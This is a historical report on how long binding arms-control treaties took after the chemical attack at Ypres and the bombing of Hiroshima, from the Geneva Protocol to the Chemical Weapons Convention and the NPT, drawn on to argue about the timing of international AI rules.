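# From weapons disaster to binding treaty: the delays after Ypres and Hiroshima, and whether AI rules should wait for a disaster

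## The two timelines and how the delays are counted

People who ask how long binding international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) might take if governments wait for a disaster first often look back to poison gas and the atomic bomb. German troops released chlorine on the Allied trenches near Ypres, in Belgium, on 22 April 1915. Governments signed a treaty against using such weapons ten years later, and one against owning them in 1993. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, in Japan, on 6 August 1945. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, was founded in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, followed in 1968.

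The argument from these dates is that governments should negotiate AI rules now rather than wait for a disaster. Both attacks showed the world what the weapon could do, yet binding rules still took between a decade and most of a century. AI is changing much faster than that, so governments that wait for an AI disaster will get their rules too late.

Lena Trabucco, who works on military law and technology at the University of Copenhagen, traces the history of gas weapons from Ypres to the treaties of 1925 and 1993 in an essay on AI weapons for the Hoover Institution, an American think tank. She concludes that "waiting for disaster leaves law behind". *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, an opinion piece in the Financial Times, makes a similar argument from nuclear history: Washington proposed UN control of nuclear resources less than a year after Hiroshima, and a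 stable peace could still take decades to establish. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, give much the same advice without the focus on weapons. Both worked on the UN's advisory body on AI, and they want willing states to start building an international AI agency before any catastrophe.

The length of the delay is hard to state because people choose different end points. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that anyone who knows the history of nuclear weapons and hears of "the nuclear treaty" will ask which one. A limited test ban came in 1963, followed by the NPT and then a series of arms-limitation agreements. There were also several regional nuclear-free zones.

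In this report, a demonstration is the first event that shows the world what a weapon or technology can do, such as Ypres or Hiroshima. A lag is the time from a demonstration to a legal milestone, and it is defined only when the milestone is named.

### How a treaty comes to bind

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* adds that the parties must have intended to create legal rights and duties. An agreement's title has very little effect on whether it is binding. The four agreements that matter most here are titled protocol, convention, statute and treaty, and all four bind the states that joined them. A "declaration" can bind too, but governments often choose that word to announce an aspiration without taking on a duty.

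Negotiators first settle the text, a step called adoption. At an international conference, this requires a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The text then opens for signature. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, when a treaty also requires ratification, a signature shows only that the state is willing to continue the process. A state that has signed must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it has not yet accepted the treaty's obligations.

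A state accepts a treaty's terms by ratifying it. To do this, the government sends a formal document to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. Ratification can come well after signing because a government may need its parliament's approval and may have to pass new laws at home. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

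Most treaties among many states enter into force only after a set number of ratifications, sometimes followed by a waiting period, so a treaty may not apply to anyone even after some states have ratified it. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the 1993 treaty against owning chemical weapons, needed 65 ratifications and then another 180 days. Hungary supplied the 65th. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, dates Hungary's deposit to 31 October 1996 in *States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention as at 16 June 2018* (2018). The convention took effect 180 days later, on 29 April 1997.

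From that day a treaty binds only the states that have consented to it, so each country has its own delay. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center, the United States ratified the 1925 gas treaty, the Geneva Protocol, on 22 January 1975, almost sixty years after Ypres. China and France joined the NPT only in 1992, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA. The OPCW's list shows that Russia came under the CWC in December 1997, about seven months after the convention took effect, and Syria in October 2013. Israel signed the convention on the first day, 13 January 1993, but had not ratified it as of June 2018.

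A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, which excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state, if the treaty allows it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the Geneva Protocol with the reservation that it would stop binding them if their enemies, or their enemies' allies, failed to respect it. Looking only at the date of ratification can therefore lead us to overestimate how much a government gave up on that date.

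### Use, possession and verification

Arms treaties also differ in what they forbid. Under a ban on use, a state may own a weapon but may not use it in war. The Geneva Protocol bans the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons, but states may still develop, produce and stockpile both, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Geneva Protocol* (2008).

A ban on possession removes that freedom. The CWC forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI as the convention took effect, called it the most comprehensive disarmament treaty ever negotiated.

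The treaties also differ in verification, the means by which parties check on one another. A ban on use is easier to check than a ban on possession, because a gas attack leaves casualties and witnesses even if the attacker denies it, while a stockpile can be hidden. For governments to rely on a ban on possession, states therefore need to declare what they hold and inspectors need to verify it. The Geneva Protocol has no inspectors, but the CWC has a standing organisation to do this. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, a page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes the convention as the first multilateral agreement to eliminate a whole category of weapons of mass destruction under universally applied international control.

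Verification can also exist with hardly any ban behind it. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) tasks the IAEA with spreading the peaceful benefits of atomic energy and ensuring, "so far as it is able", that the help it provides or supervises does not further any military purpose. Neither aim forbids a state to build a bomb. A country that had its own uranium and reactors and didn't need the agency's help could join in 1957 and continue a weapons programme.

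The NPT forbids some of its members to build nuclear weapons, but not all. CVCE's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1 July 1968)*, from a European research archive, describes the two classes of members. The first is the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They may not help others to get the weapons. Every other member promises not to make or acquire them, and the IAEA verifies that promise. The five keep their arsenals but accept the goal of disarmament, which is a much weaker commitment than a prohibition. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* calls it the only binding commitment to that goal by the nuclear-weapon states in any multilateral treaty.

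### The dates

The official records agree on the key dates. The Geneva Protocol dates come from UNODA's *1925 Geneva Protocol*, the CWC dates from the OPCW, the IAEA dates from the agency's *Statute* page, and the NPT dates from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (Non-Proliferation Treaty or NPT)*. Each delay is the time between two dates, given in completed years and months and then to the nearest year.

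| Demonstration | Legal milestone | Date | Lag | Nearest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ypres, 22 April 1915 | Geneva Protocol, signature | 17 June 1925 | 10 years 1 month | 10 |
| Ypres | Geneva Protocol, entry into force | 8 February 1928 | 12 years 9 months | 13 |
| Ypres | CWC, opening for signature | 13 January 1993 | 77 years 8 months | 78 |
| Ypres | CWC, entry into force | 29 April 1997 | 82 years | 82 |
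| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | IAEA Statute, entry into force | 29 July 1957 | 11 years 11 months | 12 |
| Hiroshima | NPT, opening for signature | 1 July 1968 | 22 years 10 months | 23 |
| Hiroshima | NPT, entry into force | 5 March 1970 | 24 years 6 months | 25 |

How long it took to ban gas depends on which milestone is counted. After Ypres, it took about 10 years to get signatures on a ban on use, 78 to get them on a ban on possession, and 82 for the ban on possession to gain legal force. After Hiroshima, it took about 12 years to set up a nuclear agency, 23 to open a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and 25 to bring that treaty into force. A writer could therefore choose 82 years to alarm readers or 10 to calm them without getting a date wrong. The LessWrong post says that after the failed proposals of 1946 there was no agreement to stop proliferation for "several decades",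 but the gap was 22 years if measured to the NPT's opening.

UNODA gives 8 February 1928 for the Geneva Protocol's entry into force, but according to NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, the Protocol took effect for each signatory on the day that signatory deposited its own ratification. No minimum number of ratifications was required, so 1928 marks only when the Protocol first came into operation. The other discrepancies are a few days or weeks, too small to matter when the delays last decades. The conference that wrote the IAEA Statute approved it on 23 October 1956, but the text is dated 26 October, when it opened for signature. The NUS Centre for International Law's *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* gives 1 July 1968 as the NPT's date of adoption, while the OECD agency gives 12 June.

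Little of the delay came after signature. The Geneva Protocol took two years and seven months to enter into force after it was signed, the CWC four years and three months, and the NPT one year and eight months. The IAEA Statute took nine months, by which time 26 countries had ratified it, according to World Nuclear News in *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017).

UNODA puts the negotiation of the CWC at twelve years, ending in September 1992. Including the wait for entry into force, the process took about 17 of the 82 years. For the other 65 or so, the negotiation that produced the convention had not begun. Anyone who uses the 82-year figure to estimate how long an AI treaty would take should keep in mind that it measures how long governments went without a verified ban on possession, not how long they took to make one.

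The gap between 82 years for gas and 25 for nuclear weapons is also poor evidence that diplomats had become quicker, because the agreements at the end of those two periods do such different things. With gas, governments agreed on a prohibition early and waited another seven decades for inspectors. With nuclear weapons, they set up the inspecting agency first, when no worldwide treaty forbade anyone to have the bomb. A standing international inspectorate therefore took 82 years for gas and 12 for nuclear weapons. A worldwide treaty that forbids all its members to use the weapon took 10 years for gas, far fewer than for nuclear weapons.

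By that last count, the nuclear delay is 72 years. In 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. The treaty opened for signature on 20 September 2017 and entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to UNODA's *Treaty overview*. Its parties may not develop, test, make, own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it the first binding instrument to prohibit the weapons comprehensively, in remarks that Africanews carried in *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026).

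That is true for the states that have joined. When the treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, 75 states had joined and another 26 had signed but not ratified, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). The same article put the number of warheads still in the world at more than 12,000. The countries that own those warheads strongly opposed the treaty, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *First-Ever Treaty to Ban Nuclear Weapons Enters into Force* (2021), and have not joined. For them, no treaty yet does for nuclear weapons what the CWC does for chemical weapons, so the delay since Hiroshima, now 81 years, is still growing.

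## Gas warfare and the ban on its use, 1899 to 1928

Governments had a rule against poison gas sixteen years before Ypres. In 1899 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia invited other governments to a peace conference at The Hague, mainly to slow the growth of armies and navies. The delegates declined to limit either, but they adopted declarations against particular weapons, including gas. In the International Committee of the Red Cross's text of the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties agreed to "abstain from the use of projectiles" whose "sole object" was "the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases".

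This declaration was binding. It took effect on 4 September 1900, according to the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles* entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. It applied only in wars between its parties, and it stopped applying to a war as soon as a non-party joined either side.

The United States cast the only vote against the 1899 Hague declaration on asphyxiating gases. Britain made its vote conditional on unanimity and did not join until 30 August 1907, the date of the British minister's letter in the Foreign Office's treaty records (FCDO, 1907).

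### Mahan's objection

The American naval delegate, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, gave three reasons for his vote. Davis's *Working memoranda the rules of war on land*, a briefing for the American delegation to the second Hague conference in 1907, reproduces them in full. First, Mahan argued that no army had a working gas shell, so delegates would be voting without knowing whether such shells would decide battles or cause more injury than was needed to disable an enemy. Men would "be able to vote intelligently" only after somebody had built one. Second, people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too, and every navy now used them without scruple. Third, he found it illogical to worry about choking soldiers with gas when everyone accepted that a torpedo might drown four or five hundred sailors at midnight.

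Eight years later Davis agreed with him. Davis could find no such shell and no government trying to make one, and he thought the first conference had been wrong to ban weapons that did not exist. He advised that the Americans should favour dropping the declaration if the second conference reopened it, but that the matter was too unimportant for them to raise themselves.

Another American delegate in 1899, Captain William Crozier, saw a different weakness in the conference's proposed ban on bullets that expand in the body. The text described how the bullet's jacket was made, and Crozier warned of the "danger in attempting to cover a principle by the specification of details", since a designer could avoid the specified details and still violate the principle.

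The gas declaration had the same fault. It banned only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread gas, so it did not cover shells that scattered both shrapnel and gas, or gas released from cylinders.

### Ypres

The German army used the first of these gaps in October 1914, when it added an irritant to shrapnel shells. Jones (2015), in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, considers this technically legal under the Hague rule. The British and Indian troops under fire did not notice the irritant. In January 1915 the Germans fired tear gas at the Russians near Bolimów, in Poland, but the cold kept the liquid from vaporising. French soldiers had been using tear-gas grenades since August 1914 with equally poor results, according to Faith (2016) in *Gas Warfare*.

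Fritz Haber, who directed a chemical research institute in Berlin, then suggested opening cylinders of chlorine in the front line and letting the wind carry the gas to the enemy. German industry had plenty of chlorine, and the army believed that the Allies could not make enough to retaliate. General Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, approved a trial at Ypres over the moral and military objections of two senior commanders. Faith traces the new method to the failure of the earlier shells, so the wording of the 1899 declaration may have had little influence on the choice of cylinders.

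Soldiers carried nearly 6,000 heavy cylinders into the trenches south of Ypres and waited two weeks for a suitable wind, but none came. They moved the cylinders to the north of the town and waited again. Late in the afternoon of 22 April, they opened the valves along about six kilometres of front. Jones puts the quantity of gas at 150 tonnes, while Hughes (2015), in a centenary article for the Independent, gives 168.

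The French reservists and North African soldiers opposite had no masks. Chlorine irritates the lungs until they fill with fluid, and men who breathe enough of it drown. Most of the defenders ran. By nightfall the Germans had advanced two and a half miles, the largest gain since trench warfare began, and had taken more than 1,800 prisoners and about fifty guns. They had no reserves ready to continue the advance, partly because Falkenhayn intended the attack mainly as a diversion while he moved troops east. Canadian and Belgian units held the flanks.

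Nobody knows how many people the gas killed that day. Jones thinks it killed between 800 and 1,400, and he blames Allied propaganda for the much higher figure of 5,000. The Allies had a strong motive to exaggerate because they wanted to turn opinion in the neutral United States against Germany. The Germans held the ground where the victims fell, and their reports mention few dead, though the Germans had a motive to understate the number. A hundred years later, Hughes still repeated the figure of 5,000 dead, with another 10,000 injured.

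The Allies might have been ready, since at least two German deserters had described the plan in detail and one or both had produced crude masks. But gas had achieved so little until then that Allied officers expected it to fail again. They reasoned much as Mahan had, giving the warning little weight because they had never seen the weapon work.

Rudolf Binding, a German officer, predicted in his diary two days after the attack that the world would first be outraged and then copy it. Five days after the attack, the British cabinet told Lord Kitchener, the war minister, to "use anything he could get invented". On 25 September 1915, five months after Ypres, British troops released chlorine at Loos, in northern France. The wind was unfavourable there too. More than 2,500 British soldiers went to hospital as gas cases, and seven died. The British reported no German deaths from the gas.

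### Phosgene, mustard gas and the wartime totals

Chlorine was easy to protect against. Within weeks British soldiers were tying pads soaked in neutralising solutions, sometimes urine, over their mouths. Each side then looked for gases that would get past the other's masks. In December 1915 the Germans attacked the British with phosgene, which is much more poisonous than chlorine, and the Allies soon used it as well. The British had improved their masks in time to limit the damage, but had to improve them again when the Germans raised the concentration.

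In 1916 artillery shells became the preferred way to deliver gas because they depended less on the wind. Shells filled only with poison violated the wording of the 1899 declaration as well as its spirit. The cylinder loophole thus mattered for only about a year, and better wording would probably not have stopped armies willing to break the rule openly. On a plain reading, the declaration had also lapsed by April 1917 at the latest, when the United States, which had never joined it, entered the war.

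The Germans introduced mustard gas at Ypres on the night of 12 July 1917. It is an oily liquid that burns the skin, eyes and lungs, so a mask alone gives too little protection. It also evaporates slowly, so contaminated ground could injure soldiers days later. The first bombardment used 50,000 shells. According to Jones, British medical stations admitted 2,143 casualties from it, of whom 95 died. Haber is said to have warned that Germany should use mustard gas only if it could win within a year, because after that the Allies would be making their own, as in fact they were.

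In February 1918 the Red Cross appealed to both sides to stop using gas, the first attempt after Ypres to restore a ban. Neither side agreed. The Allies were catching up with Germany in gas production by then, and they didn't trust the Germans to keep an agreement. Both alliances were expecting to use more gas. The armies used about 3,900 tons in 1915 and about 65,000 tons in 1918.

For the war as a whole, Faith relies on the historian L. F. Haber, the chemist's son, who counted 496,000 gas casualties, killed and wounded, in the four armies with dependable data:

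| Army | Gas casualties |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 186,000 |
| France | 130,000 |
| Germany | 107,000 |
| United States | 73,000 |

Even these figures are estimates, because wartime records were poor. Popular accounts often give totals of a million or more. Much of the difference is probably because the table leaves out Russia, whose losses historians still dispute. Jones puts deaths from gas at about 18,000, less than 0.2 per cent of all battlefield deaths. Gas injured far more people than it killed, which its defenders cited in its favour for years.

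### From Versailles to Geneva

The first new rule after the war applied only to the defeated countries, while the victors kept their gas and their factories. The Treaty of Versailles, in 1919, forbade Germany to have chemical weapons, along with tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Similar clauses covered Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria.

A general ban met more resistance at first. In May 1920 the military advisers of the League of Nations, the new international body for keeping the peace, concluded that gas was no crueller than other weapons and that governments could not prohibit it. Mahan had argued much the same in 1899, but the advisers had four years of gas warfare as evidence. Some veterans agreed. J. B. S. Haldane, a British scientist who had experienced both gas and an infected shell wound, said that the pain from gas was negligible by comparison. Mahan had expected a demonstration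 to settle whether gas was especially cruel, but informed people still disagreed after gas had caused half a million casualties.

The League's Council rejected the advice and sent the question back, prompted by reports in England that the Americans had found a way to spray gas from the air. The Hoover Institution essay credits the gas clouds over Ypres with motivating the eventual treaty, and the memory of the war clearly mattered. But the League also acted out of fear of a future attack on cities rather than trenches. Its experts warned in a 1923 report that gas would give an immense advantage to any power with hostile intentions, and that such a power could easily hide its preparations.

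At the Washington conference on naval arms in 1921 and 1922, a committee concluded that states could forbid the use of gas against civilians but that limiting its use against soldiers was impossible. This compromise won little support. After a survey found that most Americans favoured a complete ban on use, the American delegation, led by Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes, proposed one. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty that included the ban. The US Senate approved the treaty seven weeks later by 72 votes to none.

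The 1922 Washington treaty banning the use of gas never took effect. All five signatories had to ratify it, and France objected, but only to its restrictions on submarine warfare. If the negotiators had put the two weapons in separate treaties, five major powers might well have had a binding ban on using gas about seven years after Ypres instead of ten.

The next attempt also began as something else, a League conference on the international arms trade that opened in Geneva in May 1925. Theodore Burton, a congressman and American delegate, proposed banning the export of chemical weapons. A technical committee rejected this because it would leave countries without a chemical industry vulnerable to those that had one. Many of the chemicals also had civilian uses, and according to *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, the negotiators had no legal basis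 for regulating them while no treaty outlawed the weapons themselves.

The conference therefore went back to a ban on use, which the Americans had already drafted in Washington. Poland asked for bacteriological weapons to be added, and the delegates attached the expanded ban to the conference's final documents as a protocol. They signed it on 17 June 1925, about six weeks after the conference opened. The war, the failed treaty of 1922 and the wait for another occasion to negotiate took up most of the ten years since Ypres.

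### What the Protocol required

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is very short. Its parties accept a prohibition on using asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases in war, together with "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", and extend it to bacteriological warfare. This wording corrected the mistake in the 1899 declaration, because it covers the substance however an army delivers it. On 18 May 1915, less than a month after Ypres, a member of the House of Commons had asked whether any agreement forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. Harold Tennant, a junior war minister, conceded that the declaration mentioned only projectiles, but he insisted that its purpose was obviously to stop the gas (UK Parliament, 1915).

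The Protocol also built on the failed 1899 declaration. Its preamble, reproduced in *The Geneva Protocol*, part of an online exhibition on chemical warfare, states that treaties binding most of the world's powers had already declared the prohibition. The negotiators could therefore present the ban as existing law that every state should now accept. Jones is more critical of the 1899 declaration, arguing that people who had believed in it were so angry when it was broken that they may have abandoned restraint faster than if it had never existed. Both views can be true. The declaration did not protect the soldiers at Ypres, but it made the next treaty easier to write.

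The Protocol limited governments only weakly. It did not restrict their stockpiles, and its parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves", so the text did not protect countries that had not joined. The reservations made by Britain, France and the Soviet Union further reduced their commitment to a promise not to use gas first.

The reservations also made the stockpiles more important, because a government that kept the right to retaliate needed gas weapons and soldiers trained to use them. Without inspectors, it had to assume that its rivals were preparing too. No body existed to investigate an alleged attack or punish the attacker.

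### Why the United States stayed out for fifty years

The United States had proposed the ban in Washington and helped to revive it in Geneva, and President Calvin Coolidge expected the Senate to approve it as easily as in 1922. He sent the Protocol to the Senate in January 1926. Senator William Borah's Foreign Relations Committee did not report it until June, and the full Senate took it up only on 13 December. By then opponents had had almost eighteen months since the signing to organise, compared with seven weeks in 1922.

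The most determined of them came from the Chemical Warfare Service, which the army had set up in 1918 to make gas and protect soldiers from it, and which was at risk of closure once the war ended. General Amos Fries, who had organised the first American gas regiment and later ran the Service, campaigned to save it with speeches and articles. He enlisted the chemical industry and the American Chemical Society, the chemists' professional body, at least 500 of whose members had served in the Service during the war. According to *U.S. Chemical Warfare Service*, from the same online exhibition, he succeeded in 1920, when Congress made the Service a permanent branch of the army. So when the Protocol reached Washington, gas already had the support of the chemical industry and a government office with its own budget.

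*U.S. Ratification Failure* lists their arguments against the treaty. They said that gas was humane and that using more of it would make wars shorter, that a ban would leave the country unprepared, and that no treaty could keep armies from using a weapon they knew how to make. The survival of many gas casualties gave the first argument some support, but they ignored the men who spent months in hospital with burned lungs and infected blisters. The events of 1915 also supported their doubts about treaties. But those doubts were a reason not to rely on the Protocol alone, and the United States could have joined and kept its defences, as Britain and France did.

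A dozen veterans' organisations sent petitions against ratification, but the American section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom published a pamphlet, reproduced by the historical archive publisher Alexander Street, that urged people to press Congress to ratify. The Service's arguments mostly failed to persuade the country, according to University of Illinois Press' *Chemical conflict*, an article about Faith's history of the Service. *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*, an encyclopedia entry, says that most people thought gas immoral and that many in the military doubted its value.

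The Protocol needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, so its opponents could block it with more than a third of the votes. The White House made this easier by never securing public support from the War and Navy Departments, which leaned towards the Protocol. Senators instead got their expert advice from James Wadsworth, the chairman of the Military Affairs Committee, who spoke for the Chemical Warfare Service and had been the only senator to speak against the treaty of 1922. Only five senators spoke in December 1926. The Protocol went back to Borah's committee without a vote and stayed there for about twenty years.

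President Truman withdrew the Protocol from the Senate in 1947, along with other treaties that the Senate had never acted on. President Nixon submitted it again in 1970, after renouncing the first use of lethal chemical weapons, but by then American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. His administration held that the Protocol did not cover either, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee disagreed. The dispute lasted until President Ford renounced the first use of both in war, with some exceptions. He signed the ratification in January 1975, and the United States, like Britain and France, reserved the right to use gas in retaliation.

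Although the United States long remained outside the Protocol, American presidents observed it, according to *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*. But other governments had only American policy to rely on, and a later president could change it. Japan, another of the five powers that had signed in Washington, did not ratify the Protocol either. The ban therefore left out two of the states most able to wage a gas war when it first took effect in February 1928.

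## From the Geneva Protocol to the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1928 to 1997

Italy ratified the Geneva Protocol in April 1928, without reservations, and broke it less than eight years later. Its army invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Ethiopia joined the Protocol within weeks, so the treaty bound both sides when Italian aircraft began dropping mustard-gas bombs that December. The aircraft later sprayed liquid mustard gas over soldiers, villages and streams. Few Ethiopian soldiers had masks, and contaminated grass could injure the many who went barefoot.

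Italy defended its use of gas in Ethiopia as a reprisal for the killing of a captured airman, but the Protocol's text made no exception for reprisals. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, though not on oil, and it added none in response to the gas. Emperor Haile Selassie described the spraying to the League's Assembly on 30 June 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions the next month. The Italian defence ministry did not admit the attacks until 1996.

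Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, so the treaty did not protect China, which had joined in 1929. Japanese troops used tear gas and vomiting agents there from 1937, and soon added mustard gas. China complained to the League, whose Council replied in May 1938 that international law condemned toxic gas. In June 1942 President Roosevelt, whose country was not a party either, warned that the United States would retaliate in kind if Japan kept using gas against China or any other ally. Japanese gas attacks became rarer later in the war, but Japan was also losing by then, so it is hard to know how much the warning contributed.

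Egypt sent troops to North Yemen in 1962 to defend a new republic against royalist tribes. Its aircraft dropped gas bombs on royalist villages from 1963, and on a larger scale in 1967, when one attack on the village of Kitaf killed some 200 people. Red Cross doctors examined victims of a later attack and found signs of gas. Egypt denied using it. U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, said the facts were in dispute and he could do nothing. The United States, which was using tear gas in Vietnam, was reluctant to press the matter.

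The legal position differed from war to war. The table gives the year each state joined the Protocol, and includes Iraq's later war against Iran.

| User | Target | User joined | Target joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1935–36 | Ethiopia | 1928 | 1935 |
| Japan, 1937–45 | China | 1970 | 1929 |
| Egypt, 1963–67 | North Yemen | 1928 | 1971 |
| Iraq, 1983–88 | Iran | 1931 | 1929 |

The Protocol covered the wars in Ethiopia and Iran but, by its terms, not those in China and Yemen. Whether it applied made little difference to what other governments did. In all four wars, the target could not retaliate with gas on a comparable scale.

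### Why the armies in Europe held back

In the Second World War, all the main armies in Europe stockpiled poison gas, but none used it regularly on the battlefield. Moral revulsion cannot explain this in Germany's case, since the Nazi government murdered more than two million people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers and gas vans.

Fear of retaliation explains more. In September 1939 Britain and Germany assured each other that they would observe the Protocol if the other side did. In May 1942 Winston Churchill announced that Britain would use gas on German cities if Germany used it against Soviet troops. By then Germany secretly had tabun, the first nerve agent, which a German chemist had discovered in 1936 while looking for insecticides. The Allies had nothing like it, but Hitler's advisers told him in 1943 that they probably did, because related research had appeared in open journals,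 and this mistake helped deter Germany from using tabun.

Gas was also inconvenient because it slowed an advancing army, which had to cross the ground it had contaminated. The German army depended on horses, which were hard to protect. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany. They advised against it because gas would hamper the Allied armies in France and expose British cities to reprisals. Britain had also planned in 1940 to spray mustard gas on its own beaches if the Germans landed. The Protocol did not stop British leaders from considering gas, but it may have had an indirect effect by discouraging officers between the wars from building plans around a weapon their governments had promised not to use first.

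Keeping the option of retaliation was also dangerous. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship at Bari, in Italy. The ship was secretly carrying mustard-gas bombs in case the Germans used gas first. More than 600 people went to hospital with mustard injuries, and over 80 of them died.

### Biological weapons go first

The use of gas in Yemen and Vietnam put chemical weapons back on the agenda of the disarmament talks in Geneva in the late 1960s. Most governments there wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, as the Protocol had. In August 1968 Britain proposed separating them. It argued that armies still valued chemical weapons and would not give them up without inspections, but that a ban on possessing biological weapons might be possible sooner.

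In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons altogether and ordered the American stock destroyed, which made the proposal much easier to accept. His advisers saw little military use for the weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Developing germ weapons further might also show poorer countries a cheap way to kill many people.

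The Soviet Union at first objected that a separate treaty on biological weapons would take away the pressure for a chemical ban. It changed its position in March 1971, and negotiators finished the text that year. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons and commits them to keep negotiating on chemical ones.

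Governments agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) so quickly, and accepted it without inspectors, because they thought they were giving up very little. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other four permanent members each had a veto. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, notes that the BWC has no formal process for inspection or verification and relies on what states report voluntarily.

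The Soviet government, one of the treaty's three depositaries, exploited this gap almost at once. In the 1970s it expanded a secret germ-weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Wasil and colleagues point out that defectors exposed the programme, which the BWC had failed to detect. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would learn companies' secrets.

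Britain was right that separating biological from chemical weapons would produce a treaty sooner. The Soviet objection also has some support, since the chemical ban took another two decades.

### Deadlock in Geneva and gas in Iran

In 1972 the Soviet Union proposed a chemical weapons treaty modeled on the BWC, under which each state would check its own compliance. Western governments wanted foreign inspectors on site. American and Soviet negotiators met privately from 1976 to 1980 and agreed on much of what a ban should cover, but not on compulsory inspections, which Moscow regarded as legalized spying. The talks lapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Conference on Disarmament, the multilateral negotiating body in Geneva, set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980. The group spent its first years mostly on definitions and on how states should destroy their stocks.

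Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. By 1983 its army was on the defensive against much larger Iranian forces, and it began using mustard gas to break up their attacks. It added tabun in 1984, the first confirmed use of a nerve agent in war. UN specialists examined patients and unexploded bombs in Iran in March 1984 and confirmed the use of both substances.

In March 1984 the Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons without saying who had used them, and it did not name Iraq until March 1986. Many governments were more worried about an Iranian victory than about Iraq's use of gas. The United States publicly criticised Iraq for it in March 1984 but restored full diplomatic relations that November. The most practical response came from a group of Western countries that began meeting in 1985, at Australia's suggestion, to coordinate export controls on the chemicals Iraq was buying.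 The CIA later estimated that gas had killed or injured more than 50,000 Iranians. Iranian officials have given figures of about 100,000.

On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked Halabja with gas. Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just captured the town, which is in the Kurdish part of Iraq. Estimates of the dead, nearly all civilians, run from about 3,200, the number of names a Human Rights Watch researcher collected, to 5,000, the figure Kurdish authorities use. Thousands more were injured but survived. The Security Council responded in May by condemning the use of chemical weapons in the war and telling both sides to refrain from it. In August, six days after the war ended, the Council promised to consider "appropriate and effective measures" against any future user, but it imposed no penalty on Iraq for five years of gas attacks.

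### From the American draft to the final text

Vice-President George Bush presented a complete US draft treaty in Geneva in April 1984, a few weeks after the UN report on Iran. Its most important provision was the challenge inspection, which would require a government to admit inspectors to any site within 24 hours of another party's request, with no right to refuse.

The offer clearly favored the United States, because it covered sites that governments owned or controlled, which meant almost everything in the Soviet Union but not most private American companies. The Reagan administration was also asking Congress for money to make new chemical weapons, and critics suspected that it had written the draft for Moscow to reject. The Soviet Union did reject it, but negotiators now had a full text to work from, and Washington had publicly committed itself to a very demanding standard.

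In April 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons. On 6 August, Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, told the conference that his government now accepted compulsory challenge inspections with no right of refusal. This removed the main obstacle of the previous fifteen years. In October, Soviet officers showed foreign diplomats their munitions at a base at Shikhany, on the Volga.

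Some Western officials then had second thoughts about allowing unlimited inspection of their own laboratories and bases. In 1991 the United States, with Britain, Australia and Japan, proposed a weaker version that let the host delay entry for several days and cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. Much of this proposal survived in the final text, so the treaty's inspections are less intrusive than those the United States had demanded and the Soviet Union had accepted.

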